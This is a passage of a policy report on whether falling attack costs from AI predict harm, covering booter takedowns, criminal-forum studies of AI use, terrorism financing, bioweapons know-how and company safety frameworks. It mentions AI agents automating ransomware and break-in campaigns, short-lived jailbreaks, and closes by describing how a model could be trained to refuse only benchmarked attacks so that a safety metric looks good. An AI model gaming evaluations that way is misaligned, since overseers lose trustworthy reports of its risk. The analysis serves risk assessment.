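Denial-of-service attacks have continued to grow. Their number more than doubled in 2025, according to the *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* from Cloudflare, which sells protection against them. Attacks of more than one terabit per second rose from 130 in the first quarter of 2026 to 805 in the second, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare says 1 Tbps DDoS attacks grew sixfold in the second quarter* (2026). Booters are probably not responsible for most of these very large attacks, since Vu and colleagues note that booter attacks are often too weak to take down a major site.

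### What police action did to booters

Police and forum owners have repeatedly tried to disrupt the booter market. Collier and colleagues measured the effects of the first three actions in the table, and Vu and colleagues measured the effects of the last two.

| Action | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
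| Police seize one large booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 web domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | 20% to 40% | About 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | Minimal | |

More than half of the booter sites seized in December 2022 came back, typically within a day, but they attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors than before. Smaller services took over much of the business, and by some measures the number of attacks soon exceeded its earlier level, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*. After an operation led by Dutch police in April 2018, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge.

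Researchers disagree about how much the December 2018 operation helped. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) describes a seized booter whose replacement site was among the world's million most popular websites three days later. It concludes that seizing websites does not help victims, because the machines that relay the traffic stay online. Collier and colleagues suggest that this research found a smaller effect than they did because it did not allow for the usual rise in attacks around Christmas.

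A much cheaper measure worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. The number of attacks on British targets stopped growing while the advertisements ran, then began growing again soon after they ended. Attacks on American targets kept rising while the advertisements ran.

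Restricting payments also helped. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of one service's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin.

These measures could work without changing the advertised price, because they made it harder to find or pay for a working site, or made customers more afraid of being caught. An analyst who tracked only subscription prices could have seen no change while attacks fell by a third. Estimates of the cost of misuse should include these obstacles, even though few of them have a stated price.

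### Rented ransomware and sexual deepfakes

By about 2015, criminals could rent ransomware in return for a share of the ransom, so they needed little money up front. Lusthaus (2025) illustrates how serious the business had become with the 2021 attacks on the American fuel supplier Colonial Pipeline and the software company Kaseya. He describes the groups responsible as highly professional and organised.

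The six-year delay is a loose estimate, since ransomware did a lot of damage in between, but it fits the six-stage model. Renting ransomware made it easier to start carrying out attacks, while the largest attacks also required people who could manage a team and collect the money. The fall in gangs' income per claimed attack in 2025, described in an earlier section, could be a sign of saturation or of better-prepared victims.

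There is less evidence on the price of sexual deepfakes. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) quotes a 2023 forum advertisement offering fake nude images of real people for about $1 each. In early 2026, users of the social network X began making sexualised images of real people with Grok, its built-in image generator, and the outcry led to calls to ban the whole platform.

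The price was already low in 2023, at $1 an image. Grok saved its users at most a dollar an image, but they also no longer had to find a seller or learn special software. The delay of almost three years is the time until mass use, not until the first serious harm, since such images had harmed many people before 2026.

Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of these services to see how well AI companies' safeguards work. If a mainstream model makes the images for free, few people will pay a specialist. A high price would suggest the safeguards are working, though it could also mean demand has risen.

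### What criminals say about AI

Hughes and colleagues also ran one of the largest studies of how criminals use AI. They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". The search found 97,895 discussion threads that began between November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 10, 2025.

Two researchers then analysed 3,203 of these threads. They sampled 600 at random, half of them spread across topics that software had identified. A language model chose the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about programming or hacking with AI, and about four-fifths of those were relevant. This selection should have made successful hacking with AI easier to find, so the lack of success stories is more convincing than it would be in a purely random sample.

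The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw. People who could already program said it saved them time. Beginners got little out of it and did better with the ready-made scripts that the forums had offered for years. AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier, partly because most cybercrime already needed little programming skill. Many newcomers also wanted friends and status, which they could not get from a chatbot.

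AI was more useful in schemes that earned very little per attempt and already relied on automation, such as networks of fake social media accounts, websites filled with text to attract search traffic, and some romance scams. Even in these schemes, offenders complained of saturation. Google's AI summaries were reducing the number of visitors to spam websites, so the owners generated more pages to make up for it. Some romance scammers thought they were losing victims to chatbots.

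Safeguards also made a difference. After late 2024, forum members complained that ways around the restrictions on mainstream models were hard to find and usually stopped working within days.

The researchers later extended their data to July 10, 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads. The extra seven months added about 11,000 threads a month, compared with about 2,600 a month before, although changes in the archive's coverage could explain some of the increase. From January, many forum members began using Claude for programming, but mostly for the ordinary coding that any business needs. Beginners still struggled to produce anything useful. Others finished a program and then complained that they couldn't make money from it, which suggests that writing software had not been their main obstacle.

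Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had transformed hacking, forum members would be selling the new tools and sharing their methods. This is a reasonable argument about beginners, who often want to show off, but it is weaker for a gang with a profitable method, which has good reason to keep quiet. Silence is also hard to interpret. Discussion of writing articles with AI declined after an early peak, and the researchers think this may be because the practice had succeeded and become routine.

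*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) studied a smaller set of discussions from January to July 2025. The data came from Flare Systems, a security company where Paquette works, and covered both invitation-only and open forums. An AI search tool returned 12,707 threads. The researchers kept 163 of them, containing 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors. They excluded deepfake pornography and investment schemes that looked like attempts to cheat other criminals.

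They concluded that criminals were still at the "experimental curiosity stage", and that fraud looked more promising to them than writing malicious software. Almost a third of the conversations showed a high level of technical expertise, so these doubts did not come only from beginners.

Some forum members worried about getting caught. They believed AI companies monitored users and cooperated with the police, and they suspected that sellers of criminal AI tools might take the data their customers had stolen. Criminals may therefore be much more reluctant than other people to buy a $20 subscription.

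Dupont and colleagues base their analysis on Everett Rogers's work on how innovations spread. Rogers called the first 2.5% of people to adopt something new "innovators". The researchers think criminal use of AI was still limited to a small group of this kind, but 163 conversations cannot show what share of criminals had adopted it. Some contributors may also have been security analysts posing as criminals.

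### Signs of growing use

AI companies can see what their users do, including those who never post on a forum. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account was scored from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

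In the second half, users also asked for less help preparing malicious software and more help working inside networks they had apparently already entered. Such requests were still unusual, and only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

The share of dangerous users can rise even if their number does not. Suppose Anthropic had analysed 300 accounts in the first half of the year and rated 100 of them medium risk or higher, then analysed 179 in the second half and again rated 100 that way. The share would have risen from 33% to 56%. The company chose accounts for which it had enough detail, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the actual increase.

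The score also measures how concerning a case is rather than whether an attack would succeed. Because it includes Claude's contribution, the same criminal could get a higher score after switching to a better model. The increase is therefore stronger evidence of AI giving attackers more help than of attacks becoming more common.

Some of Anthropic's findings conflict with the forum studies. Users' technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of their score (correlation 0.28), and more low-skilled users were attempting live operations. 80% of the accounts had used the coding agent Claude Code, while Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using agents to run cybercrime operations before 2026.

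Several reports of individual attacks followed in mid-2026. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* describes three of them:

- One hacker used AI agents to automate most of a ransomware attack, including the negotiation with the victim.
- Another used AI to carry out in 72 hours an attack that would normally have taken weeks.
- A bank fraud scheme aimed at Mexican financial organisations relied partly on malicious software written by AI.

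The ransomware attack was less impressive than it first sounded. A researcher at another security company told Axios that the AI might have invented the Bitcoin address for the ransom, and that the attack had not encrypted the files in a way that allowed recovery. If so, the victim would have had little reason to pay and perhaps no way to. The attack could still have destroyed data, so an attack that fails to collect a ransom may do as much damage as one that succeeds.

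Official statistics cannot yet show a trend, because the FBI first reported AI-related scams separately for 2025. Dupont and colleagues cite early evidence from Chainalysis that AI makes online scams significantly larger and more profitable. But the most successful scammers may have been the first to adopt AI, in which case some of the difference in size and profit would have existed without it.

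### Why the sources disagree

The studies cover different periods in a fast-moving field. Dupont and colleagues' data end in July 2025, months before AI agents solved all the challenges in RAND's hacking trial. A finding that criminals saw little use for AI in early 2025 could be correct and still be weak evidence about late 2026.

The researchers also observed different people. Public forums attract beginners and small-time fraudsters, while professional gangs and government hackers have little reason to discuss their methods there. Anthropic sees only its own customers, so it would see more misuse if criminals switched to Claude from a competitor's model, and less if they switched from Claude to an open-weight model, even if the total stayed the same.

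Commercial incentives add to the confusion. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that people describe almost all cybercrimes as sophisticated, even ordinary ones. A company that has lost its customers' data looks less careless if the attacker seems brilliant, and a security firm can sell more products if the threat seems new. Dupont and colleagues give the example of a report from MIT's business school, which claimed that 80% of ransomware attacks used AI. Security professionals quickly debunked it.

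AI developers have mixed incentives to report misuse. Reports can damage a company's reputation, but they can also advertise how capable its models are and how closely it watches for abuse.

Later events have shown that criminals can use AI agents to break into many organisations. In the campaign described in an earlier section, one hacker's agents got into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. The campaign began on September 25, 2026, which was 11 weeks after Hughes and colleagues' data end. Either the practice spread very quickly or there had been little sign of it on the forums.

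The campaign also came within about six months of the models that solved RAND's challenges, a much shorter delay than in the historical cases. The comparison is loose, because a single campaign is not yet widespread harm, and spies had already used an AI agent for a large operation in 2025.

Sources disagree less about fraud. Forum researchers, the FBI and Chainalysis all report that scammers use AI, though they disagree on how much difference it makes.

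It is unclear how much AI helps beginners. The hacker in the autumn campaign gave only brief instructions, but someone still had to set up the agents and choose targets. Nobody has established how skilled that person was.

There is also no good evidence that AI has increased the total number of break-ins. The British survey used in GovAI's damage estimate implies that about 98,000 businesses a year suffer a harmful breach or attack. Even if all 100 companies in the autumn campaign had been British and seriously harmed, they would have raised that figure by only about 0.1%.

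## Does cost matter for attackers who do not seek profit?

Terrorists, harassers and states may be willing to attack at a loss, so the profit condition cannot predict what they will do. Cost still limits them, because nobody can spend more than they have. For these attackers, an act becomes possible when

cost of the act ≤ what a willing actor can muster

This budget limit applies separately to money, time and skill, since someone with savings but no training may have no way to exchange one for the other. Even an affordable act happens only if somebody wants to do it and nobody prevents it:

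attempts = willing actors × share who can afford it × share whom nobody deters or stops

The effect of a lower cost depends on how much money would-be attackers can raise. Suppose that 1,000 people want to carry out an attack, and that 900 of them could raise $1,000, 500 could raise $10,000 and five could raise $1 million. If the cost falls from $1 million to $10,000, the number who can afford the attack rises from five to 500. If it falls from $1,000 to $10, also a hundredfold drop, the number rises from 900 to at most 1,000.

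Harassers are often numerous but not very committed, so a small saving in money or effort can increase the number who are willing to harass someone as well as the number who are able to. Sexual deepfakes, for example, were already cheap but reached mass use only once they became easy to make.

A government that can pay for years of expert work could already afford most cyberattacks, so lower costs mainly let it run more of them at once. Fear of retaliation may deter it more than expense does, and cheaper attacks do not remove that fear.

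### Cheap attacks that stayed rare

Terrorism is a useful test of the budget limit because courts have recorded what some plots cost. *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015) used court documents and media reports to study 40 jihadist cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013.

| Estimated cost of the plot | Number of cells |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet spent when the plot was disrupted | 3 |
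| Under $100 | 3 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 4 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 20 |
| $10,000 to $20,000 | 5 |
| Over $20,000 | 3 |
| Unknown | 2 |

Three-quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000, and the most common source of money was the members' own salaries, benefits and savings. Other researchers estimate that several major attacks cost less than $50,000 each, including the 2004 Madrid train bombings, which killed 191 people.

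These figures leave out some costs. Oftedal did not count the cells' food and housing, and for disrupted plots she counted only what the members had already spent. Some cells also used training camps and propaganda that larger organisations had paid for. The CIA estimated that al-Qaida spent about $30 million a year before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Oftedal cites a rule of thumb that attacks take up about a tenth of a terrorist organisation's budget, so making them free would save it only about 10%.

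Even so, tens of millions of people in Western Europe could have raised $10,000. Oftedal drew her cases from a list of 123 jihadist plots over those 20 years, about six a year in a region of roughly 400 million people. Many of these plots never led to an attack. So for simple attacks, money had stopped being the main obstacle long before AI could have made a difference. A cost indicator would have shown danger in every one of those 20 years.

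The obvious explanation is that very few people want to commit mass murder. Those who do also have to avoid getting caught while they prepare. Among the cells that paid for everything themselves, 53% carried out their attack, compared with 21% of those that received outside support. Oftedal thinks self-financed cells were harder to detect because they had no financial links to known terrorists. They also tended to be smaller and to plan simpler attacks, so the difference does not show that outside money led to failure.

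Each accomplice is another person whom the police might notice, a risk that no price list includes. If AI could do an accomplice's work, an attack might become more likely to succeed even if its cost in dollars hardly changed. *Funding in Place* (Bauer and Levitt, 2022) describes a shift already under way towards lone attackers and small cells that fund themselves, which has led some critics to question the value of the usual measures against terrorist financing.

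A lack of money still limited some plots. In almost a third of Oftedal's cases, there is some record of the cell being short of funds or a member having financial trouble. None of the three plots that cost over $20,000 was self-financed. She also cites Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesia-based group that gave up several larger plans in the Philippines for lack of funds. Lower costs might therefore affect the number of terrorist attacks less than their size, because groups that would otherwise have settled for smaller attacks could afford larger ones.

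### When money did not buy competence

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money but only limited success in developing weapons of mass destruction. According to Stratfor's *The Japanese Death Cult's String of Futility* (2018), its programme, which ran from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, was the most ambitious that any non-state group has attempted. The cult spent tens of millions of dollars on it, hundreds of times the estimated cost of the Madrid bombings.

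*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) examines why the cult's biological programme failed despite its resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation. Rosenau puts some of the blame on the cult itself, because sound scientific judgement is difficult in a group that is paranoid, sometimes violent and prone to fantasy. The beliefs that make a group willing to attempt mass murder may therefore also make it worse at developing the weapons.

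But incompetence is not a reliable protection. The cult killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000 in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, using a different kind of weapon. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues concluded in a study reported by Fox News that even a seemingly marginal group can succeed through persistence and luck. They added that terrorists need time for trial and error, which is risky for them.

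AI could matter more than its effect on spending suggests, partly because a secret project that finishes sooner is less likely to be discovered. If a project has a 5% chance of discovery each month and takes 40 months, it has a 13% chance of finishing undiscovered. If better advice halves the time, the chance rises to 36%. The saving in wages might be small, but the group would be nearly three times as likely to finish undiscovered.

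### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) that bioweapons programmes rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much they spend. Her explanation centres on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing something and cannot fully put into words.

She applies the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. In one of her examples, a factory in Kazakhstan had to produce a Soviet weapon designed at an institute in Russia. The factory had extensive written instructions but took five years to succeed. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years.

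By her account, some of this knowledge belongs to teams and organisations, so no individual has all of it. Secrecy makes it harder to build up, because the measures that hide a covert programme's work also hinder learning. AI guidance is just another set of written instructions, and it can contain serious errors that a beginner would not know enough to spot.

The 2025 biology trial partly supports her, because AI gave novices no clear advantage in completing the core tasks. Her argument about errors is getting weaker as models improve, but her point about hands-on skill does not depend on the quality of the advice.

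The main reply, from a University of Cambridge overview, is that AI may not transform the risk but could erode the barrier of tacit knowledge, especially as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. Where a machine can do the work reliably without a skilled technician, someone who could never have learned to do it might be able to pay for it instead. The machine's owner could still refuse suspicious customers, a safeguard that open-weight models lack.

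Automation would also have to reach every difficult stage. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that most assessments look only at the earliest stage of a weapon's development, although each later stage needs different expertise. If attackers have a limited budget, making one stage easier adds no new attackers while they still can't complete another. The number of people able to complete every stage could stay at zero through years of falling costs, then rise when the last obstacle is removed. An indicator based on average cost would give little warning of that rise.

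### Will destroying the world keep getting easier?

*Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* describes a joke by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about the fear of falling skill requirements. In his "Moore's Law for Mad Science", he proposed that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The name refers to Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a computer chip would keep growing.

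Taken literally, the law implies a drop of 15 points every 22.5 years. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145, and about one in 44 has an IQ above 130. If the threshold fell from 145 to 130, about 17 times as many people would be capable, so a slow decline in the skill required can produce a rapid rise in the number who have it. But the remark includes no data to support the rate, and IQ is a poor measure of what stops attackers. Aum's failure had a lot to do with how the group worked together, which individual IQ tests don't measure.

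In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a few household materials. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, and some people would have used the bomb out of hatred, for extortion or out of curiosity. Bostrom considers it lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be very hard to make.

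He hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at policing and international cooperation. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

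The argument about the kind of danger in the bomb example uses the same terms as the budget limit. Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". If one person in ten million belonged to this group (an invented share), it would have about 800 members worldwide. If ability is unrelated to motive, the expected number of people with both is 0.0008 when one person in a million has the necessary ability, and eight when one in a hundred has it.

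Oftedal's cases suggest that the share of people willing to kill strangers is small but not zero. The list she used contains 110 cells, or about one for every 3.6 million people over 20 years. The list covers only one ideology, and wanting to attack a train or a newspaper is very different from wanting to end civilisation.

Bostrom also points out that ease and destructiveness trade off. A weapon that five semi-skilled people could build in a year might be survivable if it damaged part of a city, but not if a single use could kill billions. Cost alone is therefore not enough to rank dangers. A small fall in the cost of a weapon that could kill billions would matter far more than a large fall in the cost of one that could damage part of a city.

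The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), that he had not yet seen a data series showing small groups becoming more destructive over time. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons by an index of lethality. The index had risen steeply through history, but an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

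This is good evidence against a steady decline like the one in Yudkowsky's joke. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which requires only one sufficiently bad invention, at any time. A reader of Hanson's post also objected that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to develop. People who download an open-weight model do not pay its development costs either.

### Too few events to learn from

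To calibrate a cost indicator, researchers have to compare falls in cost with the harm that followed. Suppose that some extreme harm happens once every 20 years on average, and that a fall in cost doubles the rate to once every ten. If the events are independent, the chance of seeing none over a period is

chance of no events = e^(−rate × years)

Over the next decade, the possible outcomes would be as follows:

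| Events in ten years | If the rate stayed the same | If the rate doubled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 37% |
| One | 30% | 37% |
| Two or more | 9% | 26% |

A decade with no disasters, or with one, would be unsurprising whether the average rate was one every 20 years or had doubled to one every 10. To have about an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers would have to wait 180 years, long enough to expect nine events at the old rate, even if they knew that rate exactly. Thirty years without an event would not be very reassuring either, because the true rate could still be as high as one per decade.

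Fraud is far more common than catastrophic attacks. The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, or about 61 a day, and chance hardly affects a yearly total of that size. Better records could make up for much of what fraud victims fail to report, but they cannot provide data on catastrophes that have not happened.

Researchers could also count failed attempts, which are more common than successes, but this adds little for biological programmes like Aum's. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes Aum's programme as one of only two known non-state efforts of its type. With a count of two, the true average number of such efforts in a period of the same length could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7. Undiscovered attempts would add to the uncertainty.

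Calibrating the indicator on fraud and applying the result to rare attacks would assume that both respond to cost in the same way. Fraudsters have a reason to attack more people whenever more targets become profitable, but hardly anyone attempted the terrorist attacks in Oftedal's study, even though they had been affordable for years.

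## How would a cost figure become a forecast of harm?

To turn a fall in cost into a forecast, someone has to estimate how many more attacks will follow, how many will succeed and how much damage each success will do. In December 2025, a team led by the research group SaferAI published estimates of this kind for nine types of attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calculates the expected damage from each type by multiplying four factors:

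expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For example, if 1,000 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success does $100,000 of damage, the expected damage is $50 million a year.

The team links the four factors, which do not include cost, to AI models' test scores by asking experts what a given score would mean in the real world.

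### From a test score to a number of attackers

The team first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers almost no help. They then ranked the problems in each of two test sets by difficulty and chose five as markers of AI ability. The sets were Cybench, the hacking-competition problems from an earlier section, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

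Nine cybersecurity experts considered one scenario, in which a criminal gang attacks small companies with ransomware. For each marker, they imagined an AI that could solve that problem and every easier one, and estimated what each factor would then be. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those limits. After an online discussion, they estimated everything again.

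The team assumed that an attack has to pass every stage, so the chance of success is itself the product of the success rates at each stage. If an attack has five stages and each works 60% of the time, about 8% of attempts succeed. Raising each stage to 70% more than doubles the overall rate, to about 17%. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them to show how uncertain the total is.

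This takes a lot of expert time. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each person, and only nine of the 43 specialists the team approached took part. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. In the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

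The AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two. The decreases were partly due to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the original estimates had, which can lower an average. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

The test scores are also an imperfect starting point. The team found no suitable test of social engineering (tricking people), so even the phishing scenario relies on hacking problems. An open-weight model has since solved all 40 Cybench problems, so Cybench scores can't rise further. A cost figure could still show progress, because the same attacks can keep getting cheaper.

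### What a tenfold fall in cost might do

A simple way to describe how a lower cost changes the total number of attempts is

new attempts ÷ old attempts = (old cost ÷ new cost)^e

where the exponent *e* measures how strongly attackers respond. Suppose that an attempt in the example above used to cost $100 and now costs $10, while the chance of success and the damage per success stay the same.

| Response | e | Attempts per year | Attackers' total spending | Expected damage |
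|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | | 10,000 | $1 million | $50 million |
| Weak | 0.2 | 15,800 | $158,000 | $79 million |
| Proportional | 1 | 100,000 | $1 million | $500 million |
| Strong | 1.5 | 316,000 | $3.2 million | $1.6 billion |

The highest forecast is 20 times the lowest, although all three use the same cost, success rate and damage. In a proportional response, attackers spend as much as before and make ten times as many attempts. The response is weaker if something else limits attackers, such as the supply of money mules, and stronger if the lower cost attracts new ones.

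If better defences halved the success rate, the forecasts would be about $40 million, $250 million and $790 million. With a weak response, harm would fall even though attacks had become ten times cheaper.

The SaferAI team did not estimate *e*, and information on the number of attackers and attempts is sparse. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, including damage, than about probabilities, although this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total, so better data on attempts would address only part of it.

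It is hard to estimate *e* from past changes in cost because recorded attacks may not track actual attacks. Suppose the cost of an attack falls tenfold and recorded attacks double, which implies an *e* of 0.3. If most of the increase came from better detection and actual attacks rose by only 20%, *e* is 0.08. If many attacks went unrecorded and the actual number quadrupled, *e* is 0.6. After a further hundredfold fall in cost, there would be 1.4 times as many attacks if *e* is 0.08 and 16 times as many if it is 0.6.

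Phishing is one of the few cases with some evidence of how falling costs affect harm. ChatGPT made convincing emails much cheaper to write from November 2022, but *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* reports that the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, counted a gradual rise in phishing until March 2023, then a sudden drop that it attributed to the closure of a programme that gave away free web domains. Attackers apparently responded much less to cheaper writing than to the loss of free domains. They may just have been slow to adopt AI, but an analyst who assumed that phishing would rise in proportion to the fall in cost would have predicted an enormous increase.

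### Three other approaches to risk

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (February 2025) lists lower cost as one of four reasons for attackers to adopt AI, along with attacking many targets at once, needing less expertise and evading defences. A separate analysis covers how much harm would follow, which depends on who the attackers are, whether the attack is new and how many more people could now carry it out. The framework produces a judgement rather than a number, which avoids false precision but cannot show whether a tenfold fall in cost matters more than a threefold one.

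To show how tests can misjudge what attackers want, the paper cites Herley's argument that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. For those scammers, a cheap, fluent email has little value.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment into three stages: whether an AI system can plausibly do the harmful task, how well it does it, and whether anyone uses it that way. Cost-effectiveness belongs to the second stage, along with quality, reliability and improvement over existing methods. A low cost therefore makes misuse more likely, but only monitoring and investigations, which miss some cases, can show that it is happening. The plausibility stage can also mislead, because a system that fails a test may succeed with better instructions or tools. If every attempt fails, the measured cost per success is infinite,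 but that may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a GovAI paper by Halstead and Righetti (2026), comes closest to a damage forecast. It covers malicious software that spreads between computers by itself and destroys or encrypts their data. Halstead and Righetti multiply three quantities: the probability that a class of attackers can launch a major worm, the probability that at least one of them is willing to, and the damage it would do. They think the main bottleneck is an "elite exploit", code that takes control of widely used software without the victim doing anything.

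The cost of an attack helps determine which classes of attackers can carry it out, because they differ in budget, staff and skills. A professional hacker working alone has up to $10,000 for an operation, while a well-known criminal gang has up to $1 million. Halstead and Righetti use survey-based estimates of 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers and 100 to 1,000 such gangs. If an attack that once required a gang came within reach of a lone professional, the number of capable attackers would rise about 100-fold, in proportion to the hundredfold fall in the budget required. This calculation doesn't estimate how many of them would want to attack.

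The expected damage would grow more slowly than the number of capable attackers, because the calculation covers only the first major worm in a year. Suppose each capable attacker has a one-in-10,000 chance of launching one that year. The chance of at least one worm is then about 5% with 500 capable attackers and about 99% with 50,000. The number of attackers rises a hundredfold, but the expected damage from a first worm rises only about twentyfold, and further falls in cost could raise it by at most another 1%.

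In 2017, someone leaked elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, which removed the bottleneck by making the hardest part of a worm freely available. Within two months, attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage, roughly a quarter of the figure that Murphy and Stone cite, and that NotPetya caused about $10 billion. But Halstead and Righetti also attribute the major worms of recent years to states, so amateurs did not necessarily take advantage of the leak, even though they had often launched worms before 2005.

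Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters. They asked participants to suppose that openly available AI enabled a quarter of lone professional hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of work. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, a forecast that Halstead and Righetti now consider too conservative.

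### Damage, skill and cost in current rules

A forecast can influence a decision about an AI model only if the rules for that decision use it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applies the company's Preparedness Framework to its Astra model. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and the European Union has a voluntary Code of Practice that helps companies comply with its AI Act.

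| Rules | Damage | Skill or ability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Catastrophic", with no dollar figure | Helping people with basic technical training make weapons, or replacing a rare expert | Only for automating AI research |
| OpenAI | More than $100 billion | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws without step-by-step guidance | None |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Added harm on a severe scale | Substantial help with high-impact attacks | None in the cyber threshold |
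| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | No dollar figure | Levels of capability that each company defines | Not required |

Google DeepMind has come closest to using cost as a measure of risk. In February 2025, its framework set one cyber threshold at a tenfold or greater reduction in the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks. The September 2025 version replaced this with a threshold based on added harm. The new threshold is closer to what matters but harder to test directly, because a laboratory can measure a tenfold saving, while estimating added harm also requires estimating how attackers will respond.

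Anthropic's policy shows that a company can write a rule based on cost, though the policy has no cyber threshold. One way for models to reach its threshold for automated AI research is to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. A model can meet the description of that level whether an attack costs $50 or $50,000.

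None of these thresholds suits many small harms. Anthropic leaves less severe misuse to its Usage Policy, and Halstead and Righetti note that company safety frameworks generally cover only especially severe risks. SB 53 counts economic damage above $1 billion only if it comes from a single incident. At the $136 per victim that Heiding and colleagues assume, phishing would need about 7.4 million victims to cause $1 billion in losses, and even then no single incident would come near the threshold. OpenAI's $100 billion threshold is a fifth of GovAI's estimate for all cybercrime in a year.

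The EU rules leave the most room for adding up small harms. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harms that spread widely, and under the Code, companies estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. But the Code's specified cyber risk is large-scale, sophisticated attacks, so a company could follow the Code closely and still give ordinary fraud little attention.

### When people act on the figure

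If a cost figure decided whether a company could release a model, the company would have a reason to make that figure look high. Crossing a threshold is expensive. When early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level, OpenAI announced stronger research security and wider monitoring in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. According to Constantin, the new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead.

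A developer could raise the measured cost without making crime any more expensive. It could test the model with an inefficient agent, or calculate fees at list prices when attackers use cheap subscriptions. It could also train the model to refuse a known set of attacks, such as those used to calculate a cost index, but not close variations of them. The official cost per success would then be infinite, while an attacker who changed the task slightly might still pay $20.

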